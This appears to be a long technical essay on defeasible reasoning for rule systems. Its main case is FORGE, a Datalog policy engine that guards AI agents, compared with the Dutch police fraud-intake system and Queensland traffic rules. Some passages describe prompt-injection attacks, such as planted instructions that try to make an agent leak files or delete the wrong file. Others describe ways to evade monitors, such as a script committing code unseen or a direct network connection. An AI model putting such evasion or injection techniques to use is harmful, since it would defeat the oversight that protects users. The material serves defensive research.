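Both assumptions can fail. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that monitors of tool calls miss what happens inside a tool, for example when an agent runs a script it wrote earlier and the script commits code. Their system enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, where such actions are visible. FORGE also monitors two common web-request libraries, but a program can bypass this by opening a network connection directly. As for the second assumption, FORGE is no better than Cedar at detecting a false fact in its input.

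### What an "untrusted" label does

Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, opens a confidential file, and then proposes an email to an address outside the company. The document might contain text meant to trick the agent into leaking the file. Palumbo and colleagues block the email with this rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The label "Tainted" comes from two more rules, slightly simplified here:

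```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

The second rule has "Tainted" on both sides, so it is recursive and carries the label along a chain of dependencies of any length. "HasSecret" spreads from the confidential file in the same way. The email depends on both the document and the file, so it receives both labels and "Deny" follows.

The "Tainted" label has the effect of an undercutting defeater. An agent's proposal to send an email is normally some evidence that the user wants it sent, since the agent is working on the user's request. If a stranger's text influenced the proposal, the agent may be doing what the stranger wants instead. That is a reason to doubt the inference from the agent's proposal to the user's wishes, but it leaves open whether the user wants the email sent. The label casts doubt on every inference that draws on the tainted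 document, however indirectly, without the policy author having to name any of them.

But the rule that uses the label is only a prohibition. It blocks the email even if there is a separate ground for sending it that doesn't depend on the document. The rule's "HasSecret" condition is unrelated to the quality of the evidence. It limits the rule to cases where a mistake would do serious harm, so a tainted email without secrets passes.

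The user also cannot easily clear up the doubt. FORGE records a user's message as depending on the last message the user saw. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention and may not reflect real causation. If the user reads the draft email and confirms it, the recursive rule labels the confirmation as tainted too. The label makes sense if the user simply trusted the agent's summary, like a manager who approves a refund after looking at the same misdated photo. It is a mistake if the user checked the address and the file independently, but the graph is the same in both cases. A policy author could add "not Verified(e)" to the first "Tainted" rule, so that a successful check on the document removes the label, but would still have to decide what counts as a check.

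Another FORGE policy comes closer to what Pollock had in mind. It blocks a coding agent in the VS Code editor from publishing code until a security scanner has passed every recent edit. A scan counts for an edit only if the graph shows that the scan came after the edit and depended on it. If the agent changes a file after the scan, the old "pass" is no longer evidence that the code is safe to publish, although the change may be harmless. The scan still counts for the earlier edits, and a new scan covers the later one. In effect, the policy's definition of a valid scan includes an undercutting defeater.

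### The refund with an "Undercut" predicate

The refund policy can treat defeaters more explicitly, by giving each ground a name and having a separate predicate for grounds that no longer count:

```
Ground("photo", a)    :- Refund(a), PhotoShowsDamage(a).
Ground("approval", a) :- Refund(a), ManagerApproved(a).

Undercut("photo", a)  :- PhotoDate(a, p), DeliveryDate(a, d), p < d.

Allow(a) :- Ground(g, a), not Undercut(g, a).
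```

The last rule allows an action if it has at least one ground that nothing undercuts. When the misdated photo is the only ground, "Allow" does not follow. FORGE must then refuse by default, because a permissive default would pay the refund anyway. When a manager has also inspected the lamp, the manager's approval is a ground that nothing undercuts, so the refund goes ahead. The date never produces a "Deny", so it cannot override the approval.

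This also removes the repetition that Cedar required. Any number of rules can conclude `Ground("photo", a)`, and the one rule about dates covers them all, as long as they all use the same name for the ground.

The camera's clock causes trouble. For the clock to undercut the argument from the date, that argument needs a name too:

```
Undercut("photo", a) :- PhotoDate(a, p), DeliveryDate(a, d), p < d,
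                        not Undercut("date", a).
Undercut("date", a)  :- CameraClockReset(a).
```

FORGE runs its policies on Soufflé, a Datalog engine that accepts negation only if the rules are stratifiable. The textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog* explains that rules are stratifiable if the predicates can be ordered so that the engine finishes computing each one before any rule uses its negation. This can be tested with a graph that has an arrow from each predicate in a rule's body to the predicate in its head, marked with a minus sign if the rule negates the body predicate. The program is stratifiable if and only if no cycle contains a minus sign. Here "Undercut" has a minus arrow to itself, so Soufflé rejects the policy.

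This policy is harmless, since an engine could settle the date first and then the photo. But the test checks only predicates, not the names in brackets, so it can't distinguish this policy from others of the same form that are circular. When the shop's and courier's logs each report tampering with the other, each report counts if the other doesn't. The textbook's rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" are circular in the same way. Either p or q alone satisfies both rules, and the program gives no basis for choosing between them.

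### A predicate for each level

Both repairs are easier to see if the policy first records which arguments attack which, and leaves it to another rule to decide which attacks succeed. Ordinary rules can produce the attacks, for example "the date attacks the photo if it is earlier than the delivery". A single general rule then says that an attack succeeds unless something undercuts the attacker:

```
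Undercut(x, a) :- Attacks(y, x, a), not Undercut(y, a).
```

This rule still fails the stratification test. The first repair is to replace it with a series of predicates, each of which negates only the one before:

```
Undercut1(x, a) :- Attacks(y, x, a).
Undercut2(x, a) :- Attacks(y, x, a), not Undercut1(y, a).
Undercut3(x, a) :- Attacks(y, x, a), not Undercut2(y, a).
```

Allow(a) :- Ground(g, a), not Undercut3(g, a).
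```

Soufflé can run these rules. In the case of the clock, the clock attacks the date and the date attacks the photo. In the case of the two logs, the reports attack each other, the courier's report also attacks the date, and the date attacks the photo. The predicates then hold of these arguments:

| | The clock had reset | Each log reports tampering with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Undercut1 | photo, date | photo, date, both reports |
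| Undercut2 | date | none |
| Undercut3 | date | photo, date, both reports |
| Result using Undercut3 | refund allowed | refund not allowed |

Both results agree with the grounded extension. However, an author who stopped at Undercut2 would get the wrong answer on the logs. At that level nothing undercuts the photo, so the shop would pay. Stopping at Undercut4 would have the same fault, and the answer would keep alternating as the author added levels.

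A policy that evaluates arguments in levels can safely stop at an odd level. All arguments are in at level 0, and an argument is in at any later level if no argument that is in at the previous level attacks it. Pollock had already proposed similar levels. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proved that the odd levels contain only arguments in the grounded extension and that the even levels contain all of them. A policy that stops at an odd level can therefore refuse a justified refund, but it will not accept a ground that is outside the grounded extension.

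Three levels are enough for the clock, and each further round of defence needs two more. If there are at most n arguments about an action, 2n − 1 levels are always enough, because each round of constructing the grounded extension either adds an argument or ends the process. The case of the logs has four arguments, so it would never need more than seven levels.

No fixed number is enough if a session can generate any number of arguments, for instance one for each report of tampering in the event graph. This follows from a result about games. Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, observe that the general "Undercut" rule is, apart from its vocabulary, a rule that database researchers had long studied, under which a position is won if there is a move from it to a position that is not won. Researchers believed for a while that stratified rules could express every query in a broad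 class that includes this one, and a 1985 paper offered a faulty proof. Kolaitis (1991), in *The expressive power of stratified logic programs*, used game trees to prove that stratified rules are strictly weaker.

### The well-founded semantics

The second repair keeps the single "Undercut" rule and changes how the engine evaluates it. Under the well-founded semantics, a statement can be true, false or undefined. For this rule, the engine can repeat two steps until neither has any further effect:

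- If an argument has no attackers, or something undercuts each of its attackers, mark "Undercut" false for it.
- If "Undercut" is false for at least one of an argument's attackers, mark "Undercut" true for it.

Anything still unmarked is undefined. In the clock case, nothing attacks the report that the clock had reset, so "Undercut" is false for the clock. It is therefore true for the date and false for the photo, and the refund goes ahead. In the logs case, every argument has an attacker, so the first step marks nothing and all four arguments stay undefined. The corresponding game position is a draw, because each player can avoid losing by repeating moves forever.

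Dung proved that this agreement with the grounded extension holds in general. He used two rules, one for "acceptable" and one for "defeated", which Ludäscher and Xia combine into one. The grounded extension is exactly the set of arguments for which "defeated" is false in the well-founded model. *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (2024) uses the same correspondence in the other direction, to find grounded extensions with algorithms for solving games.

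With three values, an engine can distinguish a disputed ground from a failed one. If the photo is the only ground and its status is undefined, "Allow" is undefined as well. The engine could send that case to a person and refuse when "Undercut" is true. FORGE blocks an action only if the engine derives "Deny", so an undefined "Deny" would not stop an action that some other rule allows. An undefined prohibition should probably block actions that are hard to undo.

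Ludäscher and Xia also show how to extract the moves in a solved game that explain a result. For the refund, these moves would form the path from the clock to the date to the photo, which is roughly the explanation a customer service manager would want.

FORGE would need a different engine for this, which Palumbo and colleagues say its design permits. Evaluation would still take polynomial time. Levels are enough when there are only a few named arguments. The well-founded semantics makes more sense when the arguments come from the event graph itself, or when people keep adding new ones.

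### How FORGE performed

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with policies that consist mostly of prohibitions, and none has a general "Undercut" predicate.

The smallest FORGE experiment tests whether an agent leaks confidential files. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini summarized a document containing hostile instructions and, in a separate task, emailed an ordinary report to a colleague. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent leaked top-secret plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations, and it always completed the ordinary task. Five trials of one attack on a small model are not enough to estimate how often attacks succeed. But once the labels are in place, the block follows from the rules, so further trials would mainly test whether FORGE intercepts every action and records it correctly.

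The customer-service experiment is much larger. It uses τ²-Bench, a set of simulated conversations in which an agent must follow a company's rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without. All the agents had the company's rules in their prompts. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail, although Gemini's rate fell slightly in both. The airline gain came from the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something at least once. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in those combinations and stayed at 84.8% in the rest, so refusals apparently helped the agents correct their mistakes.

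The airline policy also accepts evidence that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The customer must confirm every change to a reservation, but the confirmation can appear anywhere in the conversation and need not concern that reservation, so a "yes" to one change could count as consent to another. The retail policy is stricter about matching a confirmation to a particular order.

A further experiment shows how easily a policy can turn a failed ground into a prohibition. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written rules into Datalog five times, and tested each translation on three tasks with five trials per task. Eight of the 75 trials failed, seven of them on the same task, where the translated policies blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main error was requiring an acceptable reason for every cancellation. Under the airline's rules, the customer's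 reason matters only if they rely on travel insurance, which is one of several grounds for cancelling.

The hand-written policy also failed to recognize how the customer phrased the reason, but this did no harm because only the insurance ground in that policy depended on the reason. The translated policies had passed a check in which another copy of the model judged recorded decisions. That check could not have caught the error because the recordings contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed.

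FORGE adds little delay by itself. With 32 agents running at once, the median authorization took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's software. Most of the extra time comes from agents retrying after a refusal. In the experiment with confidential files, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy. These measurements cover stratified rules in Soufflé, not the speed of an engine for the well-founded semantics.

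### Blanket distrust and narrower rules

The clearest evidence on the downsides of distrust comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare two FORGE policies. One, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, and also restricts disclosures of confidential data. The other, the provenance policy, checks where the details of each action came from. The agent, GPT-4o, went through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the user's request was also repeated to the agent after each batch of tool results, as a simple prompt-based defence.

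| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The two FORGE policies are about equally secure. When Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attempts that FORGE had fully blocked, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for FIDES. The remaining successes were cases where the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE does not check. But agents completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under FIDES.

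The main reason seems to be that the provenance policy counts independent evidence. An agent that has read an untrusted document may still send a message if the destination appears in the user's request or in a list the operator maintains. The document gives a reason to distrust an address that came from it, but not one that the user typed. The FIDES policy treats both addresses alike, which is the same mistake a shop makes when it rejects a manager's approval because of the date on a photo.

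Even the narrower policy lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points compared with the repeated request alone. FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of its 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151. Under the FIDES policy, 287 runs had refusals, and the agent completed the task in 10 of them. Newer models may complete more tasks after a refusal. In the airline tasks, agents succeeded in 52 of the 68 trials where FORGE blocked at least one action, though the tasks and rules there were very different.

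The 29-point gap between the two policies does not measure the value of undercutting defeaters, because the provenance policy also checks whether the user asked for a given kind of action, such as a deletion, and whether the target is the right one. The experiment does not isolate the effect of any single rule. Both policies also work by prohibition, and neither can disregard a piece of evidence and later restore it.

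One rule in the provenance policy shows where that ability might help. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from a file listing and denies the deletion if any other listing in the agent's context points to a different file. This protects against a planted search result that contains only the file an attacker wants deleted. But a genuine listing that is incomplete also blocks the deletion, and the policy has no rule for setting such a listing aside. An undercutter against incomplete listings would allow the deletion if the engine had a trustworthy way to tell them from complete ones. AgentDojo measures resistance to planted instructions, so testing that repair would require different tasks, in which some of the conflicting evidence is bad for innocent reasons and the agent can find that out.

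## Rules that can be attacked by name: the Dutch police fraud intake system

Complaints about online shopping often rest on evidence that is incomplete or misleading for innocent reasons. A parcel may be late because the seller is a fraudster or because the post is slow. Since September 2019 the Dutch police have handled such complaints with a system built on ASPIC+. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a thesis by one of the system's developers, reports that citizens had used it more than 300,000 times.

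The police rules contain no undercutting defeaters, although ASPIC+ lets one rule attack another by name. The developers left them out on purpose, and their reasons help to show when a policy needs undercutters.

### From a complaint to advice

The police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. Citizens used to describe their case in a web form, but they often left out important facts, so analysts had to contact them. The new system automatically prompts citizens for the missing facts.

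A citizen describes what happened in their own words. The program searches this text with regular expressions (patterns of characters) for facts such as "the complainant paid" or "the product did not arrive", and the citizen can correct its mistakes on the next screen. The developers had also tried using machine learning to derive the advice directly from the text, but that approach did not account for missing facts and could not explain its advice well. There was also no good training data, because analysts had often lacked the time to ask every relevant question.

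The system then applies 43 defeasible rules to the facts. The top rule follows Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud, and lower rules connect its legal terms to things a citizen can know. The system can ask 15 yes-or-no questions. Its seven possible conclusions correspond to follow-up actions, such as accepting the complaint, rejecting it, treating it as a civil case or consulting a human expert.

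Human analysts typically assess the complaints citizens submit without relying on the system's advice, and they agree with it in about 85% of cases. Some disagreements arise because the police have learned more about a shop in the meantime. The figure covers only submitted complaints, so it provides little information about people who gave up after the system advised them not to complain.

### Doing without undercutters

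Odekerken uses a simplified ASPIC+ in which all rules are defeasible, the citizen's answers count as certain, and the only attacks are rebuttals. This simplification makes it easier for police staff to edit the rules. Odekerken found that rebuttals could model every conflict in the police's cases. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

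An example from the thesis shows how far rebuttals can go. It has four rules about a web shop:

- its web address resembles a popular shop's ⇒ the address is a deliberate misspelling
- the address is a deliberate misspelling ⇒ the shop is deceptive
- its prices are unrealistically low ⇒ the shop is deceptive
- a trustmark company has registered it ⇒ the shop is not deceptive

Suppose a shop has a suspicious address and very low prices. If the address turns out to be just the company's own name, the first argument for deception fails, but the low prices still support the conclusion. Rebutting an intermediate conclusion has removed one ground and left the other intact, as the date on the photo of the lamp should do. The trustmark, by contrast, opposes the final conclusion, so it conflicts with both grounds.

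Odekerken gives each statement one of four statuses:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that there is no argument for it.
- "Defended" means that the grounded extension contains an argument for it.
- "Out" means that there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension defeats them all.
- "Blocked" means that there are arguments for it and the dispute about them is unresolved.

If the address is the only evidence of deception, learning that it is the company's own name gives the claim "the shop is deceptive" the status "out". A trustmark would instead give the claim the status "blocked", assuming the rules are equally strong. The statuses therefore distinguish a failed ground from a disputed one, as the well-founded semantics does.

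The other way to avoid undercutters is to put exceptions among a rule's premises. In a simplified police rule that Odekerken and colleagues quote, someone is usually a victim of fraud if they paid, waited long enough, received nothing and were not dealing with a trusted web shop. This works because the system can ask about the shop before it applies the rule. The system has only 15 questions, so the rule's author can list the exceptions in advance.

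Replacing an undercutter with a rebuttal can overstate what an objection shows, though, as an introductory example in the thesis illustrates. John pays for a bike, waits three days and receives nothing, which suggests that the bike will never come. A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so John will eventually receive something. The strike makes the three-day wait poor evidence that the bike will never come, but it doesn't show that the seller posted a bike.

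An undercutter would only cancel the inference from the wait. The officer's rebuttal is also a reason to believe that the bike will arrive, so it conflicts with any other argument that it won't, such as one based on a fake tracking code. Ranking the rules could let the argument from the fake code override the rebuttal. But if the strike outranked the wait and there was no other evidence, the system would conclude that the bike would arrive.

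The police's experts also had trouble deciding at which level to place a counterargument. The police require people to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before filing a fraud complaint. Later they began to accept complaints about attempted fraud, where the buyer noticed in time and did not pay. The experts found it hard to say whether a wait of less than five days should count against these complaints too. It affects both kinds of complaint if it attacks a conclusion they share, but leaves attempts unaffected if it attacks a step that only completed fraud needs.

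### A web shop and a retracted complaint

A second police system helps analysts identify dishonest web shops. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, base an example on it that does contain undercutters. They changed the rules, partly because the real system cannot be published and partly to make the arguments more interesting, so the example is better evidence about ASPIC+ than about police practice. Three of its six rules concern the complaint:

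- d1: someone has filed a complaint ⇒ the police investigate the shop
- d2: the complaint has been retracted ⇒ not d1
- d5: the police know the shop's owner ⇒ the complaint is not retracted

If there is only a complaint, nothing attacks the argument for an investigation, so the grounded extension contains that argument. A retraction adds an argument for "not d1". Nothing attacks this argument, so it is accepted and the argument for an investigation fails. The retraction is an undercutting defeater because it cancels the complaint as a reason to investigate without showing that the shop is honest.

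Borg and Bex describe the fact that the owner is known to the police as an exception to the retraction, so it should reinstate the investigation. It does not do so under the grounded extension, because the arguments for "retracted" and "not retracted" attack each other and nothing decides between them. Only the complaint and the fact about the owner are accepted. A credulous reasoner could accept either argument, and would investigate only if it accepted "not retracted".

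The cause is the conclusion of d5. That the police know the owner is no reason to doubt that the complainant withdrew the complaint. It is a reason to investigate anyway. The rule should therefore attack d2 by name:

- d5′: the police know the shop's owner ⇒ not d2

Now nothing attacks "not d2", so the first round of the calculation accepts it along with the three facts. "Not d2" defeats the argument for "not d1", so the second round adds the investigation.

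| Known facts | Accepted conclusions besides the facts | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | investigation | yes |
| Complaint, retraction | not d1 | no |
| Complaint, retraction, known owner, with d5 | none, and the retraction itself is in dispute | unresolved |
| Complaint, retraction, known owner, with d5′ | not d2, investigation | yes |

Ranking "not retracted" above "retracted" would also restore the investigation, but the system would then conclude that nobody had retracted the complaint. Borg and Bex may have wanted the tie, since their paper is about explaining why one argument is accepted and another is not. In a working policy, the tie would be a bug that is easy to miss, because d5 reads naturally in English.

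### Knowing when to stop asking

In the repaired example, the verdict changes from "investigate" to "don't investigate" and back as facts come in, so you can't tell from the current verdict whether the next answer could overturn it. A system that stopped at the first favourable verdict would start an investigation without asking about a retraction, and one that always asked every question would waste people's time. Rebutting defeaters also cause this problem, so the police system needs a stopping rule even without undercutters. Undercutters add more ways for a late answer to change the verdict, because each can have undercutters of its own.

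Odekerken's stopping rule is called stability. Let K be the set of known facts and Q the set of all facts the system could learn by asking, including those in K. A possible future is a consistent set of facts K′ with K ⊆ K′ ⊆ Q. A conclusion is stable if it has the same status in every possible future as it has now.

If a conclusion is not yet stable, the system has to select which questions are worth asking. An answer is relevant to a status, such as "defended", if it belongs to a minimal set of further answers that would make the conclusion stable with that status, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

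Suppose the repaired web-shop rules are in force, someone has filed a complaint, and the system can ask whether it was retracted and whether the police know the owner. The investigation is defended but not stable, because a retraction could still defeat it. Learning that nobody retracted the complaint would make it stable. Learning that the police know the owner would also make it stable, because a retraction would then make no difference. Both questions are relevant at the start, but if the system learns first that the police know the owner, it can stop without asking about a retraction.

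A conclusion can be stable even if no single argument for it is. In another example from the thesis, a web shop claims to be long established, but its page on the review site Trustpilot has few reviews. A shop with such a page should have more, so this is suspicious. Nobody has yet checked when the shop registered. If it registered recently, there is less reason to expect reviews, and that argument no longer succeeds. But a new shop that pretends to be old is suspicious for that reason, so the shop is suspicious whenever it registered.

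A recent registration is therefore close to one of Chandler's justifying defeaters, because it replaces one reason for suspicion with another. A policy engine that only checked whether each ground was safe would still request the registration date, although the answer could not change the verdict.

### What it costs to look ahead

In this version of ASPIC+, a program can compute a conclusion's current status in polynomial time. Checking stability is harder because the program has to account for information that could still arrive. Each open question could end up answered yes, answered no or unanswered, so n independent questions give 3ⁿ possible outcomes.

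Odekerken proves that deciding stability is coNP-complete. A single future in which a conclusion changes shows that the conclusion is not stable, and a program can check such a future quickly. But finding one can be as hard as finding a way to satisfy a logical formula. In the proof, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each of its variables becomes a question. Each way of making a clause true becomes a rule that derives that clause, and a final rule derives t from all the clauses together. Some set of answers supports t exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so "there is no argument for t" is stable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding unsatisfiability is a standard coNP-complete problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide stability correctly in every case.

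Deciding relevance is even harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). The program has to determine whether some set of answers exists after which one more answer would settle the matter, whatever the remaining answers are.

These results are for rules with rebuttals only. Odekerken and colleagues show that, under the grounded extension, stability and relevance are at least as hard in any richer version of ASPIC+, including versions with undercutters. They also prove that if the current status can still be computed in polynomial time in a richer version, stability remains in coNP and relevance in Σ₂ᵖ. Under that condition, adding undercutters doesn't move either problem into a higher complexity class.

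Trying every future is too slow in practice. Odekerken's program took more than 2.5 seconds on a toy example with eight open questions. Its measurements extrapolate to about an hour and a half for the 15 questions in the police system.

The police system uses a polynomial-time approximation instead. It gives each statement and rule four true-or-false marks, one for each status it might still end up with. Starting from the questions and working up through the rules, it crosses out statuses that have become impossible. A statement with only one status left is stable. The method is sound, so every statement it marks as stable is stable. It can miss a stable conclusion, in which case the citizen has to answer unnecessary questions. Odekerken considers that better than a wrong decision.

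The suspicious web shop illustrates this weakness. Under the published labelling rules, the argument from missing reviews might be blocked, and the argument from a recent registration might not exist. Both can't be true at once, because a recent registration blocks the first argument and guarantees that the second exists, but the marks do not record this. The method therefore leaves open whether "suspicious" is defended or blocked, although it is certain to be defended. Odekerken proves that the approximation is exact for inputs that meet certain conditions, but this example does not meet them.

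The approximation took 1.7 milliseconds on average on 160,000 sampled sets of answers to the police questions. Newer exact algorithms use answer set programming, in which a general-purpose solver searches for solutions to a set of logical rules. In Odekerken's tests, the exact method for stability was even faster than the approximation when the rules had no priorities, as in the police system. Odekerken and colleagues found that their exact algorithms for both stability and relevance were fast enough on real data for online use, so the worst-case results don't prevent their use for a rule base of this size.

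### Five researchers write the rules

People also have to write the rules, and this may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers (2026) watched five researchers in AI and law spend about 75 minutes trying to build a fraud classifier from Article 326 and posts on a Dutch consumer forum. Three worked without a language model, and the other two used ChatGPT. A tool turned their IF-THEN rules into a simplified version of ASPIC+ that had rebuttals and priorities but no undercutters. Scheffers gave them more work than they could finish, to see where they would get stuck.

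The group without ChatGPT found it hard to see which attacks their rules created until they drew the arguments on paper. They were also unsure whether a statement with no support counted as false or unknown. The pair with ChatGPT got started faster, but ChatGPT's rules fitted the example cases too closely.

Both groups misread the law to some extent. Article 326 requires an intention to benefit unlawfully, a deceptive method such as a false name or "cunning tricks", and a victim who gives something up as a result. The ChatGPT pair treated the deceptive methods as ways of being unlawful, which reduced three requirements to two. They also wrote no rules against a finding of fraud, so their system had no defeaters.

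The other group kept the three requirements, though it filed every kind of deception under "tricks". Its published rules include these:

- R2: there is a tracking code ⇒ no tricks
- R9: there are other fraud cases ⇒ fraud
- R11: no tricks ⇒ no fraud

The group ranked R11 above R9, so if a seller with other fraud cases provides a tracking code, the system concludes that there was no fraud. R11 is reasonable as law, since fraud requires deception. The problem is R2, which treats a tracking code as evidence that there was no deception of any kind. The code is at most a reason to doubt one sign of deception, that nothing has arrived. The group could have written a narrower rule even in this tool, but a rebuttal always has to support some opposite conclusion, and it is easy to choose one that is too broad.

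The study had five participants, too few to compare work with and without ChatGPT, and none of them were police officers or criminal lawyers. The tool had no undercutters, so the study cannot show whether attacking rules by name would have helped the participants or added another source of error.

### From giving advice to allowing actions

The intake system advises citizens, and human analysts decide what to do with the complaints. The police are more careful with the web-shop system, where an analyst has to check every piece of advice, because a shop they classify as dishonest goes offline. Years of use show that a public service can run on defeasible rules, but not that the rules' verdicts are reliable enough to trigger an action without a human check.

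The absence of undercutters from the police rules also doesn't show that AI agents can do without them. The police system chooses from 15 questions written in advance and treats the answers as certain, but an agent may bring evidence from documents and tools that the policy's author never considered. Stability covers only the questions on the list. If the shop's refund policy had no question about camera clocks, its refusal to accept the misdated photo of the lamp could be wrong even if it was stable.

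Asking relevant questions seems useful for agents. When the photo's date undercuts the only ground for a refund, the engine could report that a manager's inspection would settle the matter, and the agent could request one. For actions that are hard to undo, a policy could also require "allow" to be stable before the tool runs. But the agent also learns from a relevant question which answer would get its action approved, so the engine should take the answer from the manager or the shop's records, not from the agent.

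## Exceptions in law: Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic

The Dutch police could list the exceptions to their fraud rules in advance, but most areas of law have many more exceptions. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how legal exceptions work in a paper for the Aristotelian Society's 1948–49 volume, and Pollock traces the word "defeasible" to that paper.

Hart's main example is the law of contract. In English law, a contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and usually something given in return. But an agreement that meets these conditions can still fail because one side lied, made threats or took advantage of someone too drunk to understand. Hart concluded that a law student must also learn the exceptions that can follow the word "unless", and that no single condition, such as "true consent", can replace the list of exceptions. Property lawyers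 already used "defeasible" for a right that ends if a certain event occurs, and Hart borrowed the word for concepts that, like contract, have such exceptions.

An exception, one of several ways the law can defeat a conclusion, takes a case out of a rule. For example, a signed contract is binding unless someone obtained the signature by threats. The signature is then no reason to pay, but the signer may still owe the money under an earlier contract.

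A conflicting rule leaves the first rule in force and supports the opposite conclusion. For example, a red light requires a driver to stop while a police officer waves the driver on. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) identifies an implicit ranking for such cases in the UK Highway Code. Police officers and other people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules.

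A rule of evidence can bar the use of a fact to prove one point but not another. Suppose someone falls on a broken stair and the owner then repairs it. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the injured person cannot use the repair to prove that the owner was negligent. They can use it to prove that the owner controlled the staircase, if the owner disputes this, and they can prove negligence by other means. The rule exists partly to avoid discouraging repairs, so it is not only a judgement about what repairs are evidence of. But it has the structure of an undercutting defeater, because it blocks the inference from the repair to negligence and leaves open whether the owner was negligent.

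Exceptions and rules of evidence both act on a single step of reasoning, while a conflicting rule acts on the conclusion. But defeasible logic, a formal language that researchers often use for law, usually expresses exceptions as conflicting rules.

### How defeasible logic proves a conclusion

The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic in the 1980s. It has five components:

- Facts are statements taken as certain.
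- Strict rules, written with →, have no exceptions: a motorbike is a vehicle.
- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless something defeats them: birds fly.
- Defeaters, written with ⇝, can prevent a conclusion but can never establish one.
- The superiority relation, written with >, lists which rules prevail over which.

*On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* (Lam, Governatori and Riveret, 2016) gives "heavy ⇝ does not fly" as an example of a defeater. Being heavy is some evidence against the conclusion that an animal flies, but is not enough to conclude that it doesn't.

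If the facts and strict rules alone don't settle whether q is true, the logic proves q defeasibly when two conditions hold:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q is applicable, which means that the logic has proved all its premises.
2. Every rule for not-q, including every defeater, is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for q. A rule is discarded if the logic has shown that at least one of its premises cannot be proved.

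The second condition allows team defeat, in which different rules on one side can defeat different opposing rules. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a general and a bishop tell a crusader to kill an enemy, while a captain and a priest forbid it. The general outranks the captain, and the bishop outranks the priest. Neither order to kill outranks both prohibitions, but each prohibition loses to one of the orders, so under this logic the crusader should kill. ASPIC+ with the grounded extension yields no conclusion here. A variant of defeasible logic without team defeat requires a single rule that beats all its opponents.

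Defeasible deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory ([O]), forbidden ([F]) and permitted ([P]). An act is permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so a rule that permits an act conflicts with one that forbids it.

### Overtaking to the left

Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. Queensland's Rule 141 forbids drivers, except cyclists, to overtake to the left of a vehicle unless one of four conditions holds. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded the rule in a paper for a workshop whose proceedings Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022) edited. This is part of the encoding, with shorter names:

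```
r141:                                           ⇒ [F] overtakeLeft
r141_bicycle: cyclist                           ⇒ [P] overtakeLeft
r141_a:       multiLaneRoad, safeInMarkedLane,
              markedLaneToLeft                  ⇒ [P] overtakeLeft
r141_b_1:     turningRight, signallingRight,
              safeToLeft                        ⇒ [P] overtakeLeft
r141_c:       stationary, safeInMarkedLane      ⇒ [P] overtakeLeft
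```

The omitted rules cover U-turns and motorcycles that legally pass between or beside lines of traffic. The superiority relation ranks the exceptions above r141.

The first rule has no premises, so it always applies. If a truck ahead is turning right and signalling, and it is safe to pass, then r141_b_1 applies too. It outranks r141, so the driver may overtake to the left. If the truck isn't signalling and no other exception applies, overtaking to the left remains prohibited. A Cedar policy with several permits is arranged the same way.

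One exception in the encoding is narrower than the law. Rule 141 lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle if it can be "safely overtaken to the left". The encoded exception, r141_c, applies only if the driver can do so safely in a marked lane, so it doesn't lift the prohibition on roads without marked lanes. This seems to be because the encoders reused the condition they had written for multi-lane roads.

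Encoding an exception as a permission can also disable other rules. Rule 141 only exempts cyclists from its own prohibition, but r141_bicycle is an argument that they may overtake to the left, so it conflicts with every rule that forbids this. Suppose a second rule forbids cyclists to pass to the left of a vehicle that is turning left. If neither that rule nor r141_bicycle outranks the other, the logic can prove neither the permission nor the prohibition. An encoder who notices the problem can fix it by ranking the second rule above r141_bicycle.

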